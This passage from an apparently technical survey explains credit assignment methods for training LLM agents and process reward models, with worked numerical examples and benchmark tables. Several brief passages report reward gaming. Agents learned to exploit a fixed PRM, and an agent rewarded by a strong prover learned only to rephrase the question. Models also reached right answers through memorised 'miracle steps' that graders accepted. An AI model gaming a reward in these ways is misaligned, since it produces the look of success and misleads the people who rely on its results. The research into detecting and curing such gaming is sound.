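| BrowseComp-Plus (searching documents) | 48.2 | 46.6 | 55.4 |
| DeonticBench (applying laws and rules) | 52.4 | 49.4 | 56.5 |
| LocBench (finding the files to change, first guess) | 70.1 | 67.8 | 72.4 |

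The 90% interval for FOCUS's lead over GRPO is 2.4 to 12.1 points on BrowseComp-Plus and 0.6 to 7.7 on DeonticBench, but it includes zero on LocBench. With a 27-billion-parameter model, FOCUS led GRPO by only 2.0 points on DeonticBench, and that interval also includes zero.

VinePPO's low scores are weak evidence against the method, because this version used only one restart per state. When the chance of success is about 50%, estimating a step's credit from one restart per state is noisier than using the episode's outcome alone.

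The choice of restart state seems to matter. On DeonticBench, restarting from random states scored 52.7, about the same as GRPO. An existing rule that favours states with uncertain results scored 55.9, close to FOCUS.

Late in training, the agents trained with GRPO made far fewer tool calls on all three benchmarks and often submitted an answer right after writing a summary, even when they still had material to read. The agents trained with VinePPO and FOCUS kept up their tool use. Jiang and colleagues suggest that giving every step in a run the same credit makes it easy to reinforce early submissions, but they did not test this explanation separately.

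### How to test a value estimate

A developer can check a critic before using it to assign credit. The developer first saves states from early, middle and late in runs on tasks the critic has not trained on, then restarts the current policy many times from each state to get reference values. The four tests below catch different faults, but none catches a faulty grader, because the same grader scores the restarted runs.

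A critic is calibrated if, among states where it predicts about 0.7, the agent goes on to succeed about 70% of the time. This test needs only finished runs, but it is easy to pass. In the example with hard and easy tasks, the critic that recognises only difficulty is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score of 0.09 is also close to an exact critic's 0.08, which is the lowest expected score possible because chance later in the episode still affects the outcome. A better baseline is therefore the average success rate of each task, rather than the average over all tasks. A critic that does not beat this baseline has learned nothing useful about individual steps.

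**Error by distance from the end.** The developer should report the size of the errors separately for early, middle and late states, since a good average can hide large errors in one part of the run. The studies of mathematics and agents found their critics least accurate at opposite ends of the run, so the developer can't safely assume either pattern for a new task. Failed runs may also be longer than successful ones, for instance when the agent continues until it reaches a turn limit. Grouping states by the number of steps taken as well would show whether this difference in length explains the pattern.

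**Ranking alternative actions** is the most direct test of whether a critic can assign credit to steps. The developer samples several actions from one saved state, restarts the agent repeatedly after each action, and compares the critic's ranking with the ranking by measured success rate. With 256 restarts per action, a difference in success rate smaller than about 0.09 could easily be noise, so two actions that close should count as tied.

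In a random environment, the developer also has to repeat the action itself, because the critic scores the state that follows, which includes the luck of that step. In the coding example, a sloppy start looks better than a careful one if the server is up only for the sloppy start. If the server's status is drawn separately for each action, this happens in 16% of single comparisons, and even a critic with exact values would then rank the two starts wrongly. Averaging the critic's predictions over several draws for each action removes the problem.

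**Drift as the policy changes.** The chance of success from the same point in an episode changes during training. Once the coding agent has learned to pick fix x, for instance, a sloppy start with the server up has a 0.75 chance of success, but a critic trained on the earlier runs would still predict 0.45. TPPO does not address this directly, because it tracks how the value changes along a single solution, though Wang and colleagues note that the critic's target moves with every policy update.

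A developer can measure drift by restarting the latest policy from the saved states at regular intervals. The change in the reference values shows how far the target has moved, and the critic's current error shows whether it has kept up. Jiang and colleagues ran a similar check on LocBench, with 16 restarts per state from eight finished runs, and found that their critic's ranking of the states improved steadily during training. PPO's critic was less stable in the ALFWorld and WebShop experiments, where Liu and colleagues found that its training error fell at first but later rose and fluctuated. A critic that passes these tests early in training may therefore fail them later.

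## Comparing actions taken from the same state

Different runs of the same task often reach the same state. If two runs reach the same web page and click different links, their results are some evidence of which link was better. This comparison requires neither a critic nor new rollouts from a saved state.

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, built a training method, GiGPO, on this idea. Like GRPO, it attempts each task several times, usually eight, and gives each run a credit based on its final result. It then adds a credit for each step:

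1. Find every state that occurs more than once in the group, whether in different runs or twice in the same run.
2. For each visit to that state, record the action and the return that followed it.
3. Average these returns.
4. Give each action its own later return minus the average, and add this *step credit* to the credit for the whole run.

The average return from a state is a rough estimate of V(s), so GiGPO computes step credit from a single run's return, as REINFORCE does, but subtracts the group mean instead of a critic's estimate. This added about half a second to each training iteration, compared with about 363 seconds for everything else. If no state recurs, GiGPO is the same as GRPO.

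### What the comparison removes

Comparing actions taken from the same state removes the effect of luck that came before that state. In the coding example, every agent that started sloppily and found the server up has a baseline of 0.45, so none of them gets credit for finding it up. But the comparison doesn't remove luck that comes after the action, so if fix y happens to succeed, it still gets about +0.55.

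Feng and colleagues illustrate GiGPO with an agent looking at a page of search results. In one run, the agent opens the second item, which is wrong, then goes back, opens the first item and buys it. In another run, it moves to the next page and never finds the product. In the first run, the wrong click and the right click both came before the same success, so their returns would be equal if the discount factor were 1. GiGPO discounts a success more the longer it takes to reach, so the wrong click gets a lower return.

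Later experiments with GiGPO use a discount factor of 0.95. If buying takes one more click, clicking the right item has a return of 0.95, clicking the wrong item 0.86 and clicking through to the next page 0. Subtracting the average of 0.60 gives step credits of +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60. The three actions are now in the correct order, but the wrong click still gets a positive credit because the agent recovered from it.

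Step credit also works less well alone than mixed with whole-run credit. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld's household tasks with different mixtures of the two. The success rate was 84.6% with step credit alone, 85.9% with whole-run credit alone, and 93.1% with an equal mixture.

### One lucky run

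An action's credit can depend on a single run. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an ALFWorld state that eight runs reached. Seven took action A, and six of them succeeded. The other run took action B and succeeded. The success rates are 0.857 for A and 1 for B, and the average over all eight runs is 0.875, so B gets a credit of +0.125 and A gets −0.018 on average.

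This often happens even when B is the worse action. If A's true chance of success is 6/7 and B's is 0.5, B will look better in 33% of such groups. Li and colleagues found that the share of states with this kind of uneven evidence rose from 9% to 28% during training. As the agent settles on a favourite action, it tries the others only occasionally.

The problem is mostly noise, though the paper calls it a bias. If six of seven runs of A succeed, a single run of B gets a credit of +0.125 when it succeeds and −0.75 when it fails. If B succeeds half the time, its average credit is −0.31, so training discourages B over many groups. But a single update can still push the agent the wrong way, and the danger is that the error gets locked in.

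The proposed remedy, ECPO, makes two corrections. The first pulls each action's average return towards the average for the state:

adjusted return = (n × action's average + κ × state's average) / (n + κ)

Here n is the number of times the action occurred, and κ (kappa), set to 2, determines how strong the pull is. Statisticians call this pull *shrinkage*. A's return becomes (6 + 1.75)/9 = 0.861 and B's becomes (1 + 1.75)/3 = 0.917, so the gap between them falls from 0.143 to 0.056.

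ECPO then divides by the standard deviation of the adjusted returns, which largely undoes the shrinkage because pulling the returns together also makes their standard deviation smaller. B's credit after the division is +1.34, compared with +1.40 without shrinkage. Li and colleagues prove that shrinkage cuts the credit of a lucky action like B to a third or less, but their proof assumes that the divisor stays the same. GiGPO's usual version divides by the standard deviation of the eight individual returns, which is larger, and gives B only +0.38.

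That leaves the second correction, a *variance gate*, to do most of the work in this example. It multiplies the credit by the share of the variation in returns that lies between actions:

between-action variance / (between-action variance + within-action variance)

In the example, this is 0.0022 / (0.0022 + 0.1071), or about 0.02. (ECPO also multiplies by a factor that depends on the number of visits, but with eight visits that factor is almost 1.) The gate would reduce B's credit to about +0.03.

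However, the experiments used a minimum weight of 0.5 for states at least seven steps into a run where the agent had tried two or more actions and the returns varied. Other states got no step credit. B would therefore have received either no step credit or +0.67, which is more than GiGPO gives it.

ECPO nevertheless raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld from 87.5% to 92.7%. One possible reason is that it gives the same credit to every run of an action. In the example, action A has seven runs. GiGPO gives the one that failed −2.65 and each of the six that succeeded +0.38, while ECPO gives all seven the same small negative credit. Each correction alone raised the success rate to almost 90%, but Li and colleagues did not test this averaging across runs without the shrinkage, so how much it contributed to the gain is unknown.

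### Weighting credit by how much the choice matters

In *AdaStep*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that GiGPO can give the same action positive credit in one run and negative credit in another. In one shopping task, two runs correctly clicked the "three meat" flavour on the same product page. One finished in eight steps, while the other browsed further before buying the right product and took 23. GiGPO gave the click a credit of 3.33 in the eight-step run and −1.51 in the 23-step run. Both runs succeeded, so the difference comes from discounting the reward more when more steps follow the click.

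In another task, the agent had to put a cooled pot on a stove. In four runs from one group, it cleaned the pot, which did nothing to cool it. One of these runs succeeded because of its later steps, and GiGPO gave its cleaning action +4.13, compared with −0.74 in each of the three failures. The average is +0.48, so the useless action gained credit overall.

AdaStep multiplies the step credit in each state by

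w(s) = variance of Q(s,a) across actions / total variance of the return from s

This is the same ratio as in ECPO's gate, but Wang and colleagues derive it by finding the single weight that minimizes the average squared error between the step credits in a state and the true advantages. The weight approaches 1 when the choice of action explains most of the variation in returns, and 0 when later events do. AdaStep estimates it as 1 minus the share of the variance that occurs among runs of the same action.

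With these weights, the two flavour clicks get credits of 1.07 and 0.35. The lucky, successful cleaning still gets 0.86, but the other three get −0.56 each, so the average credit for cleaning is now −0.21.

In the coding example, the choice between careful and sloppy work at the start explains 4% of the variance, so w is 0.04. With an exact baseline, this weight reduces the average squared error of the credit from 0.24 to 0.0096. But giving the step no credit at all would reduce the error almost as much, to 0.01. The weight removes nearly all the noise, but it also removes nearly all the credit that favours careful work.

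Multiplying every credit in a state by the same number also doesn't change that state's signal-to-noise ratio. So AdaStep can help only by giving more weight to states where the choice of action matters and relying on whole-run credit elsewhere.

Small groups make the estimated weight unreliable. Suppose two actions are equally good and each occurs twice. The correct weight is 0, but if the four returns vary, chance differences between the actions make the estimated weight 1/3 on average.

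AdaStep estimates the weight only if the agent tried at least two actions and each occurred at least twice. Otherwise it keeps a weight of 1, so it would leave GiGPO's credit unchanged in the example where B occurred once. When Wang and colleagues used a weight of 0 in such cases instead, the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 97.6% to 92.2% on ALFWorld and from 82.4% to 80.1% on WebShop. Credit based on few samples therefore seems to help more than it hurts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that rare lucky actions are GiGPO's main weakness.

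### Sharing what happened next

ECPO and AdaStep change how much weight the noisy returns get. *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents ConCal, which is meant to make the returns less noisy. If several runs take the same action in the same state and reach the same next state, what happens afterwards in any of them is evidence about that next state's value.

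ConCal gives each arrival a value that mixes its own result with the average for all matching arrivals. The average has weight n/(n + 1) when there are n matching runs. Suppose four agents start sloppily and find the server up, and only one succeeds. Ignoring discounting, GiGPO values the sloppy start at 1 in the successful run and 0 in the others. ConCal values it at 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.40 in the successful run and 0.20 in the others. The true value is 0.45, so four runs are too few for a good estimate. But unlike GiGPO, ConCal doesn't give the sloppy start full credit for a success that a later step rescued.

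The method repeats this calculation backwards through each run, so earlier steps also benefit from the shared evidence. The result resembles a TD error and shares its limitation that a lucky fix y keeps its full credit because it is the last step.

In one WebShop task, the agent had to buy an item in the colour Zest and size 5X, and had already selected the colour. One run then selected the size but later failed, while another clicked Zest again and later succeeded. GiGPO gave the useless second click a value 6.98 higher than selecting the size, on a scale where success is worth 10. Using evidence from other runs, ConCal gave selecting the size a value 0.65 higher than the second click.

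Chen and colleagues tested the estimates by splitting each group of eight runs in half and using one half to predict the returns in the other. ConCal's squared error was 34.3% lower than GiGPO's on ALFWorld and 16.8% lower on WebShop. Most of this improvement came from shrinking the estimated gaps between actions, since rescaling GiGPO's estimates reduced the error nearly as much. ConCal ranked pairs of actions correctly 61.2% of the time on ALFWorld, up from 58.8%, and 81.8% on WebShop, up from 74.5%. Each increase amounts to about ten pairs, and the held-out returns are also noisy.

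ConCal uses one divisor for the whole batch because dividing by a separate standard deviation in each state gave small and large gaps almost the same credit. ECPO's shrinkage has the same problem.

In the main ablation, which changed only the value estimates, replacing each run's own return with ConCal's shared estimates raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 90.9% to 95.3% on ALFWorld and from 73.4% to 79.7% on WebShop, averaged over three training runs. This is fairly direct evidence that removing later luck from the credit each action receives helps, although the ablation measured success, not how often the agent takes poor steps.

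### Comparing the gains

These are the success rates, in percent, before and after each change of method. The smaller model has 1.7 billion parameters in AdaStep's experiments and 1.5 billion in the others.

| Change | ALFWorld, smaller | WebShop, smaller | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO to GiGPO | 72.8 → 86.1 | 56.8 → 67.4 | 77.6 → 90.2 | 66.1 → 75.2 |
| GiGPO to ECPO | 87.5 → 92.7 | 64.6 → 71.9 | 90.8 → 91.9 | 72.4 → 74.7 |
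| GiGPO to AdaStep | 71.1 → 73.7 | 64.6 → 65.2 | 92.7 → 97.7 | 77.6 → 82.4 |
| GiGPO to ConCal | 90.9 → 95.3 | 73.8 → 79.7 | 94.3 → 97.1 | 78.4 → 85.2 |

Adding step credit to GRPO brought the largest gains, and all three refinements improved on GiGPO in every column. But the table can't be used to rank the refinements, because GiGPO's score with a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld ranges from 90.2% to 94.3%, a wider spread than some of the gains. The papers also differ in how they chose the final model, and AdaStep allowed 30 steps per WebShop task while the others allowed 15.

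Scores on ALFWorld have little room left to improve. Wang and colleagues report that GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, completed 96.4% of the tasks with prompting alone.

### When no two runs share a state

All of these methods need states to recur, which happens unusually often in the benchmarks. Feng and colleagues found that more than 65% of the distinct states in ALFWorld groups occurred at least twice. Early in training, many of these repeats came from agents moving in loops. *3SPO* (2026) reports only about 4,150 distinct observations in 340,000 runs of GiGPO training.

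WebShop is less repetitive, and *Graph-Enhanced Policy Optimization in LLM Agent Training* (2025) calls exact overlaps between WebShop runs rare. ConCal found a directly matching next step in another run for 43.4% of WebShop actions, but it used a version of the shop with 1,000 products, while the full version has more than a million.

States repeat even this often only if they are defined loosely. If a state includes everything the agent has done and read, two runs stop sharing states as soon as their actions differ. GiGPO matches only the current observation, so it can compare agents at different stages of a task. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld in which an agent stands empty-handed at the same countertop twice, once before finding the object it needs and once after moving it.

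Such mismatches can cause an error that more runs do not remove. Suppose careful and sloppy coding agents see the same screen once the server is up, but the careful agents run some harmless command next more often. The careful agents have a 0.65 chance of success and the sloppy agents have a 0.45 chance, so the command gets credit for the careful work that came before it.

Zhang and colleagues' method, MCGPO, compares actions only when both the observation and the agent's progress through the task match. It uses half of the runs to propose pairs of actions and the other half to judge them, so an action's own lucky result cannot decide the comparison. Stricter matching leaves fewer runs for each comparison, and MCGPO drops a pair if either action is missing from the second half. It improved on GraphGPO, a related method, by 0.5 to 1.5 points with two Qwen2.5 models, and by 4.0 and 5.2 points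 on WebShop with two Qwen3 models. But it needs rules for measuring progress, and in WebShop those rules came from the program that scores the task.

Agents doing open-ended work rarely reach exactly the same state twice, so there are far fewer matching states from which to compare actions. Two coding agents may edit the same function but leave it in slightly different forms, and every later state then differs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave open how to group similar states.

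In *DiDPO*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this in programming tasks. They found that whole code changes rarely matched, so they split each change into pieces and grouped similar pieces from different runs. DiDPO credits each piece with its run's later return minus the group's average. It beat comparable methods by more than 10% with a 7-billion-parameter coding model. But its groups contain similar actions, whereas GiGPO's contain different actions from the same state. If two runs contain almost the same piece of code and only one succeeds, the difference must come mainly from the rest of the run, so the credit for that piece mostly reflects luck.

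## Process reward models and judging the step itself

When no two runs share a state, a developer can still score each step directly. A process reward model (PRM) uses the task and the run so far to score the latest step, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the finished run. Most PRMs are language models trained on labelled steps, so the meaning of a score depends on what the labels measured.

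### Correct steps and promising steps

A label can record whether a step is correct, or how likely the run is to succeed after it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) calls these labels correctness-based and value-based. Liu, Xu and colleagues point out in it that a logically correct step may not be more likely to lead to the right answer. A value-based PRM estimates Q(s,a), so it does much the same job as a critic.

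Three invented steps show how far correctness and value can differ:

| Step | Correct? | Chance of success before | After | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a function, but the next test will expose the mistake | No | 0.92 | 0.90 | −0.02 |
| Writes a sound query after deleting the only copy of the data | Yes | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Writes down a remembered answer without deriving it | No | 0.25 | 1.00 | +0.75 |

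A value-based PRM would score the broken function at 0.90 and the sound query at 0.02, although neither step changed the chance of success much. Credit therefore has to be based on the change in value rather than the value itself.

Both kinds of PRM can detect a poor step that a later step rescued. In the coding example, a sloppy start lowers the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.40 however the run ends. A correctness judge that recognises sloppy work would also mark the start down, whether or not the package server was up. But the judge cannot measure how much the sloppiness lowered the chance of success, and it may not distinguish fix x from fix y if both look reasonable.

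Only a judge that checks the correctness of the steps can detect a flawed positive that the grader accepts every time. For example, an answer the agent remembers will pass on every restart, so the value estimate is high and the success looks like skill.

### Labels from people

Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) produced the first step labels by having people mark the steps of mathematics solutions. According to *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), the 2022 study found that PRMs and outcome reward models did about equally well on the school problems in GSM8K. The 2023 study found that PRMs did clearly better on the harder problems in MATH.

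Such labels are expensive because the annotators need to understand the mathematics. Labels for one model's solutions may also be poorly suited to training a PRM that judges another model's. Lightman's dataset, PRM800K, contains solutions by GPT-4, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is partly why a PRM trained on it did worse than theirs at choosing among an open model's solutions.

### Labels from restarts

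Math-Shepherd replaces the annotators with a second model, the completer, which finishes the solution N times from the step being labelled, and a program that compares the final answers with the known one. The *soft label* is the share of correct answers. The *hard label* is 1 if at least one answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues used N = 8 to label the steps of about 440,000 solutions.

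They compared hard labels with human ones on 160 steps and found 86% agreement at N = 4. Agreement fell as N rose further, which looks odd until one works out what a hard label measures. If the completer succeeds with probability p, the label is 1 with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose a step is wrong but the completer repairs it 20% of the time. The hard label is 1 in 59% of cases with four restarts, 83% with eight and 97% with 16. More restarts bring the soft label closer to 0.2 but push the hard label towards 1. The opposite error occurs on difficult problems. If a step is sound but the completer succeeds from it only 5% of the time, all eight restarts fail in 66% of cases and the step is labelled 0.

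*SCAN* (2025) concludes that PRMs trained on such labels estimate the completer's potential to reach the answer, not the correctness of the step. Both kinds of label are still used, for example in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026).

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses binary search to find the first error in a solution with fewer restarts. The method restarts several times from the middle of the solution. If any restart succeeds, it searches the second half next, and otherwise the first. For 64 steps, this takes about six checks instead of 64. But the search relies on mistakes never being repaired later. If an agent breaks a function at step 10 and repairs it at step 20, the check at step 32 succeeds and the search skips step 10.

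Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared PRMs trained on labels from restarts, from a language-model judge and from people, using two tests. In ProcessBench, the PRM must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions. In the other test, the PRM chooses one of eight solutions, which is scored by whether its final answer is correct.

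| Source of labels | Solutions | Finding the first error (F1) | Choosing among eight (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Restarts (new data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels were the best for finding errors, even with the least data. The new restart labels were the best for choosing solutions, though no PRM in the table beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the difference between whether a step is correct and whether it is likely to lead to a right answer. Restarts measure that likelihood, which is what choosing a solution requires, and the test gives full marks to a right answer even if the reasoning is faulty.

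The detailed results support this explanation. The PRM trained on the new restarts accepted 91.2% of the fully correct solutions on GSM8K but only 41.3% on the much harder OlympiadBench, as expected if sound steps look wrong whenever the completer cannot finish the problem. The judge-trained PRM accepted 97.1% of the correct solutions on OlympiadBench but found only 24.7% of the errors, so its typical mistake is to accept wrong steps. When a solution had a right answer but a wrong step, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the step in 3.8% of cases, while one trained on human labels found it in 38.2%.

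However, ProcessBench tests correctness, so a low score on it does not show that restarts estimate value badly. Soft labels are the right target for a developer who wants the advantage of each step, though they have the sampling error of any Monte Carlo estimate. Hard labels are not well suited to judging correctness or estimating advantage, although they did better than soft labels on both tests after Zhang and colleagues cleaned the data.

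The data was cleaned by keeping a solution only if the judge and the restarts agreed on where the first error was. About 40% were kept, and a PRM trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

The distinction also matters when a developer combines step scores. Multiplying them makes some sense if each is the probability that a separate step is correct. In the coding agent's first run, the chances of success were 0.40, 0.45 and 0.25. Their product, 0.045, has no meaning as a probability, and the last value already accounts for the earlier steps. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on restarts, while products or minimums worked best for the other PRMs.

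### Progress under a second policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward a step for changing the chance of success, but they measure the change under a second policy, the *prover*. The credit for a step is

Q(s,a) + α A′(s,a)

where Q is the agent's own action value, A′ is the advantage of the step for the prover, and α sets its weight.

Outcome-only training already follows the agent's own advantages, so using them for A′ would only make the average update larger. Any benefit would have to come from less noise.

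A very weak prover doesn't help either, because it fails after every step, and a very strong one succeeds after every step. Both give changes close to zero. One way to set the strength is to give the prover K attempts by the agent and count a success if any attempt is correct. Suppose one step leaves the agent with a 0.3 chance of success and another with 0.1. The gap of 0.20 grows to 0.42 with K = 4 and shrinks to 0.03 with K = 32. If the chances are 0.6 and 0.4, K = 4 already narrows the gap to 0.10, so a prover that suits a weak agent may not suit it after training. (The hard labels of Math-Shepherd measure the same quantity, with N in place of K.)

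Setlur and colleagues tested this on MATH with Google's Gemma models. Training with the prover's advantages raised accuracy by more than seven points over training with an outcome reward model alone, and needed about a sixth as many samples to match it. The best prover for the 9-billion-parameter agent was a 2-billion-parameter model. When they instead rewarded the raw chance of success under a strong prover, the agent learned only to rephrase the question, since the prover could succeed from there anyway.

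The method typically errs when a step affects the prover's and the agent's chances of success differently. Suppose a step lowers the agent's chance of success by 0.05 but raises the prover's by 0.10, because only the prover knows how to continue. With α = 1, the method scores the step 0.05 above average, so training encourages it. This may help if the agent later learns the continuation, but until then the bias recurs on every run. Setlur and colleagues therefore require a prover that separates the agent's steps clearly without ranking them too differently from the agent.

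### Rubrics and the "miracle steps" study

A language-model judge can check a step without restarts, and judges have improved quickly. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 on ProcessBench with prompting alone, compared with 78.3 for their best PRM. A *rubric*, a list of criteria written for the task, makes the judge's standard explicit.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to counter flawed positives, which are solutions that reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning, in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They began with a 4-billion-parameter model trained on outcome-only rewards. Four annotators sorted the faults in its correct answers into six types, including the *miracle step*, where the right result appears without a derivation after confused or invalid reasoning.

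To find out where such results come from, the team made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other faults. This suggests the model had memorised some answers, but the evidence is only correlational.

The rubric reward takes three stages to build:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a rubric for each problem, asking for things like a logical link between steps or a check that a divisor is not zero.
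2. The same model scores a varied set of solutions against the rubrics, from 0 to 10.
3. A 4-billion-parameter model learns to predict these scores, and its prediction becomes the reward.

Mang and colleagues then trained the same base model again with this reward in place of the outcome reward, leaving the other settings unchanged. These are the counts for the four types of fault with reported changes:

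| Fault in a solution with the right answer | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle step | 175 | 50 |
| Operation used without checking its conditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unproven assumption that happens to hold | 213 | 167 |
| Error that does not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps fell by 71%, but errors that don't affect the answer rose by 76%. One such error is finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value. The researchers attribute the rise to longer solutions, which leave more room for small slips. This is plausible because rubric training did lengthen the solutions, but the counts alone cannot confirm it.

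The share of AIME 2024 problems with at least one verified solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. A solution counts as verified if its answer is right and Gemini accepts its reasoning. With so many attempts, a single wrong verdict can add a problem to the total, and Gemini also supplied the scores behind the reward. However, human checks showed that its verdicts were fairly accurate (F1 of 0.90) and did not favour the rubric-trained model. The verdicts alone also cannot explain the gain, because the share of problems with any right answer, whatever the reasoning, rose by about 26 points.

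The study does not show that the rubrics themselves made the difference. A much stronger model wrote them and did the original scoring, and the team did not test that model as a judge without rubrics. Also, 17.6% of the solutions that the learned scorer gave full marks were flawed.

### Step scores for agents

Whether a step is correct is harder to define for an agent. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web agent that clicks the wrong button, a mistake it can easily undo with the back button. Another agent has to leave the page where it is supposed to comment, because it must log in first.

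Two separate works named AgentPRM therefore predict value. The earlier one, *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025), labels an action with the average return of all the runs that took it from the same state. Averaging removes luck with the environment as well as later luck, but only if multiple runs reach the same state. The PRM then ranks the agent's alternative actions, and training favours the higher-ranked ones. After each round, the new agent produces 10,000 runs to train the next PRM.

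Three rounds of training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld from 64.9% to 88.1%. Retraining the PRM mattered because each agent eventually learned to exploit the current PRM. The main comparison was with prompted models, so it does not show whether outcome-only training on the same runs would have done as well.

Xi and colleagues avoid restarts and repeated states by computing labels from TD errors with GAE. Their PRM learns to predict Q for each action, and a second loss term trains it to match the change in Q from one action to the next, which they call progress. They assume the environment is deterministic, in which case progress equals the advantage.

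When the environment is random, progress includes luck. In the coding agent's second run, the careful start has a Q of 0.60. The server then turns out to be down, which is bad luck worth −0.20, and fix x has a Q of 0.70. The advantage of fix x is +0.30, but its progress is only +0.10 because progress also counts the bad luck. Fix y would lose the same 0.20, so training still favours the better fix, but a single progress score is an unreliable guide to whether a step was good.

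In a search test on WebShop, where the PRM was used to choose which actions to pursue, these labels gave a success rate of 76.0%, compared with 70.5% for labels from restarts, which used 1.9 times as many tokens. That gap is only about five or six of the 100 test tasks. The restart labels were also hard labels with N = 16, which give a 1 to nearly every repairable mistake, so soft labels would have been a fairer comparison.

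*TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does not use a learned evaluator. The method was motivated by the finding that 96.5% of a small model's early runs failed, which left 85.6% of groups with no success to learn from. Yet 72.2% of the actions in failed runs gave useful information, such as a valid operation or measurable progress.

Before training, a language model writes a rubric for each type of task. *Evidence* items cover relevant information that a step reveals, *execution* items cover parts of the task that it completes, and *invalidity* items cover commands that the environment can't carry out. During training, TRCA checks the items against the environment's visible responses, without calling a judge. One reward adds up the items that a step satisfies and subtracts for invalid commands. Another counts only the evidence and execution items that no earlier step in the run has satisfied.

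Suppose a budget of 1 is split equally among four execution items, so each is worth 0.25, and one item is picking up a mug. An agent that picks up the mug, puts it down and picks it up again earns 0.50 from the first reward but only 0.25 from the second. TRCA combines the two rewards, compares steps taken in similar states, and adds the credit for the final result.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, TRCA's WebShop score was 6.0–12.6% above those of competing methods. Its rubrics contain task information that those methods lack, which may explain part of the gain. The rubrics also do not remove the effect of luck within a single step. If two agents open equally sensible cabinets and only one finds the mug, only that agent earns the evidence credit.

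In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a short assessment of its progress before each action. Each assessment is worth +0.1, 0 or −0.1, and the method adds these values to the reward for the whole run, so every step still gets the same credit. On ALFWorld, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 86.7% with GRPO and 96.9% with the rewarded assessments. Almost half of that gain came from writing the assessments, since the model scored 91.4% when it wrote them without being rewarded for them.

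### Unusual but valid routes

A judge that knows one way to solve a task may mark down another. Sahoo and colleagues' score marked down 15 valid software repairs that differed from the reference. Setlur and colleagues go further and argue that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover an answer at all.

Mang and colleagues reply that a rubric can require sound reasoning without prescribing a method, and they told Gemini to accept any valid approach. They concede that their scorer stays fixed while the agent improves, so it may eventually score new but valid reasoning too low.

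Value-based scores don't depend on anyone approving of the method, so the web agent's detour to the login page gets credit if it raises the chance of success. But these scores can penalise an unfamiliar route that the agent cannot yet finish. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on restarts rejected 59% of the fully correct solutions, compared with 3% for the PRM trained on judge labels. This suggests that restarts are more likely than judges to penalise valid but unfamiliar routes, although the solutions were not chosen for being unusual.

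In *Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider hand-made step rewards biased and model judges noisy and inconsistent. They train a copy of the agent to prefer better runs over worse ones, then reward each action by how much more probable the copy makes it than the original agent does. No one has to define a good step, but an unusual approach can gain credit only after some run has done well with it.

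Developers can also limit how much a step judge can subtract from a run's total reward. If the judge marks each step −0.1, an unusual run that succeeds in 15 steps could end with 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, less than a failed run with neutral marks. Wang and colleagues give the marks no weight for the first 40 training steps, raise the weight to 1 by step 50, and return it to 0 between steps 70 and 80, so that only the real outcome is rewarded at the end of training. A cap on the total step reward would keep every success above every failure throughout training, but it would not stop the judge from favouring familiar routes among successful runs.

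## Counterfactual baselines and shared randomness

Methods based on TD errors remove a step's own luck only by averaging over many runs. In the coding agent's second run, the careful start had an advantage of +0.10 but a TD error of −0.10, because the package server happened to be down. A developer who can see that the server was down can make a more precise comparison by asking what would have happened with another action under the same luck.

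Averaged over the two starts, the chance of success is 0.55 with the server up and 0.30 with it down. Using these averages as the baseline, instead of 0.50 in every case, changes the credit as follows:

| First step | Server | Value reached | TD error | Credit with the server in the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | up | 0.65 | +0.15 | +0.10 |
| Careful | down | 0.40 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Sloppy | up | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
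| Sloppy | down | 0.20 | −0.30 | −0.10 |

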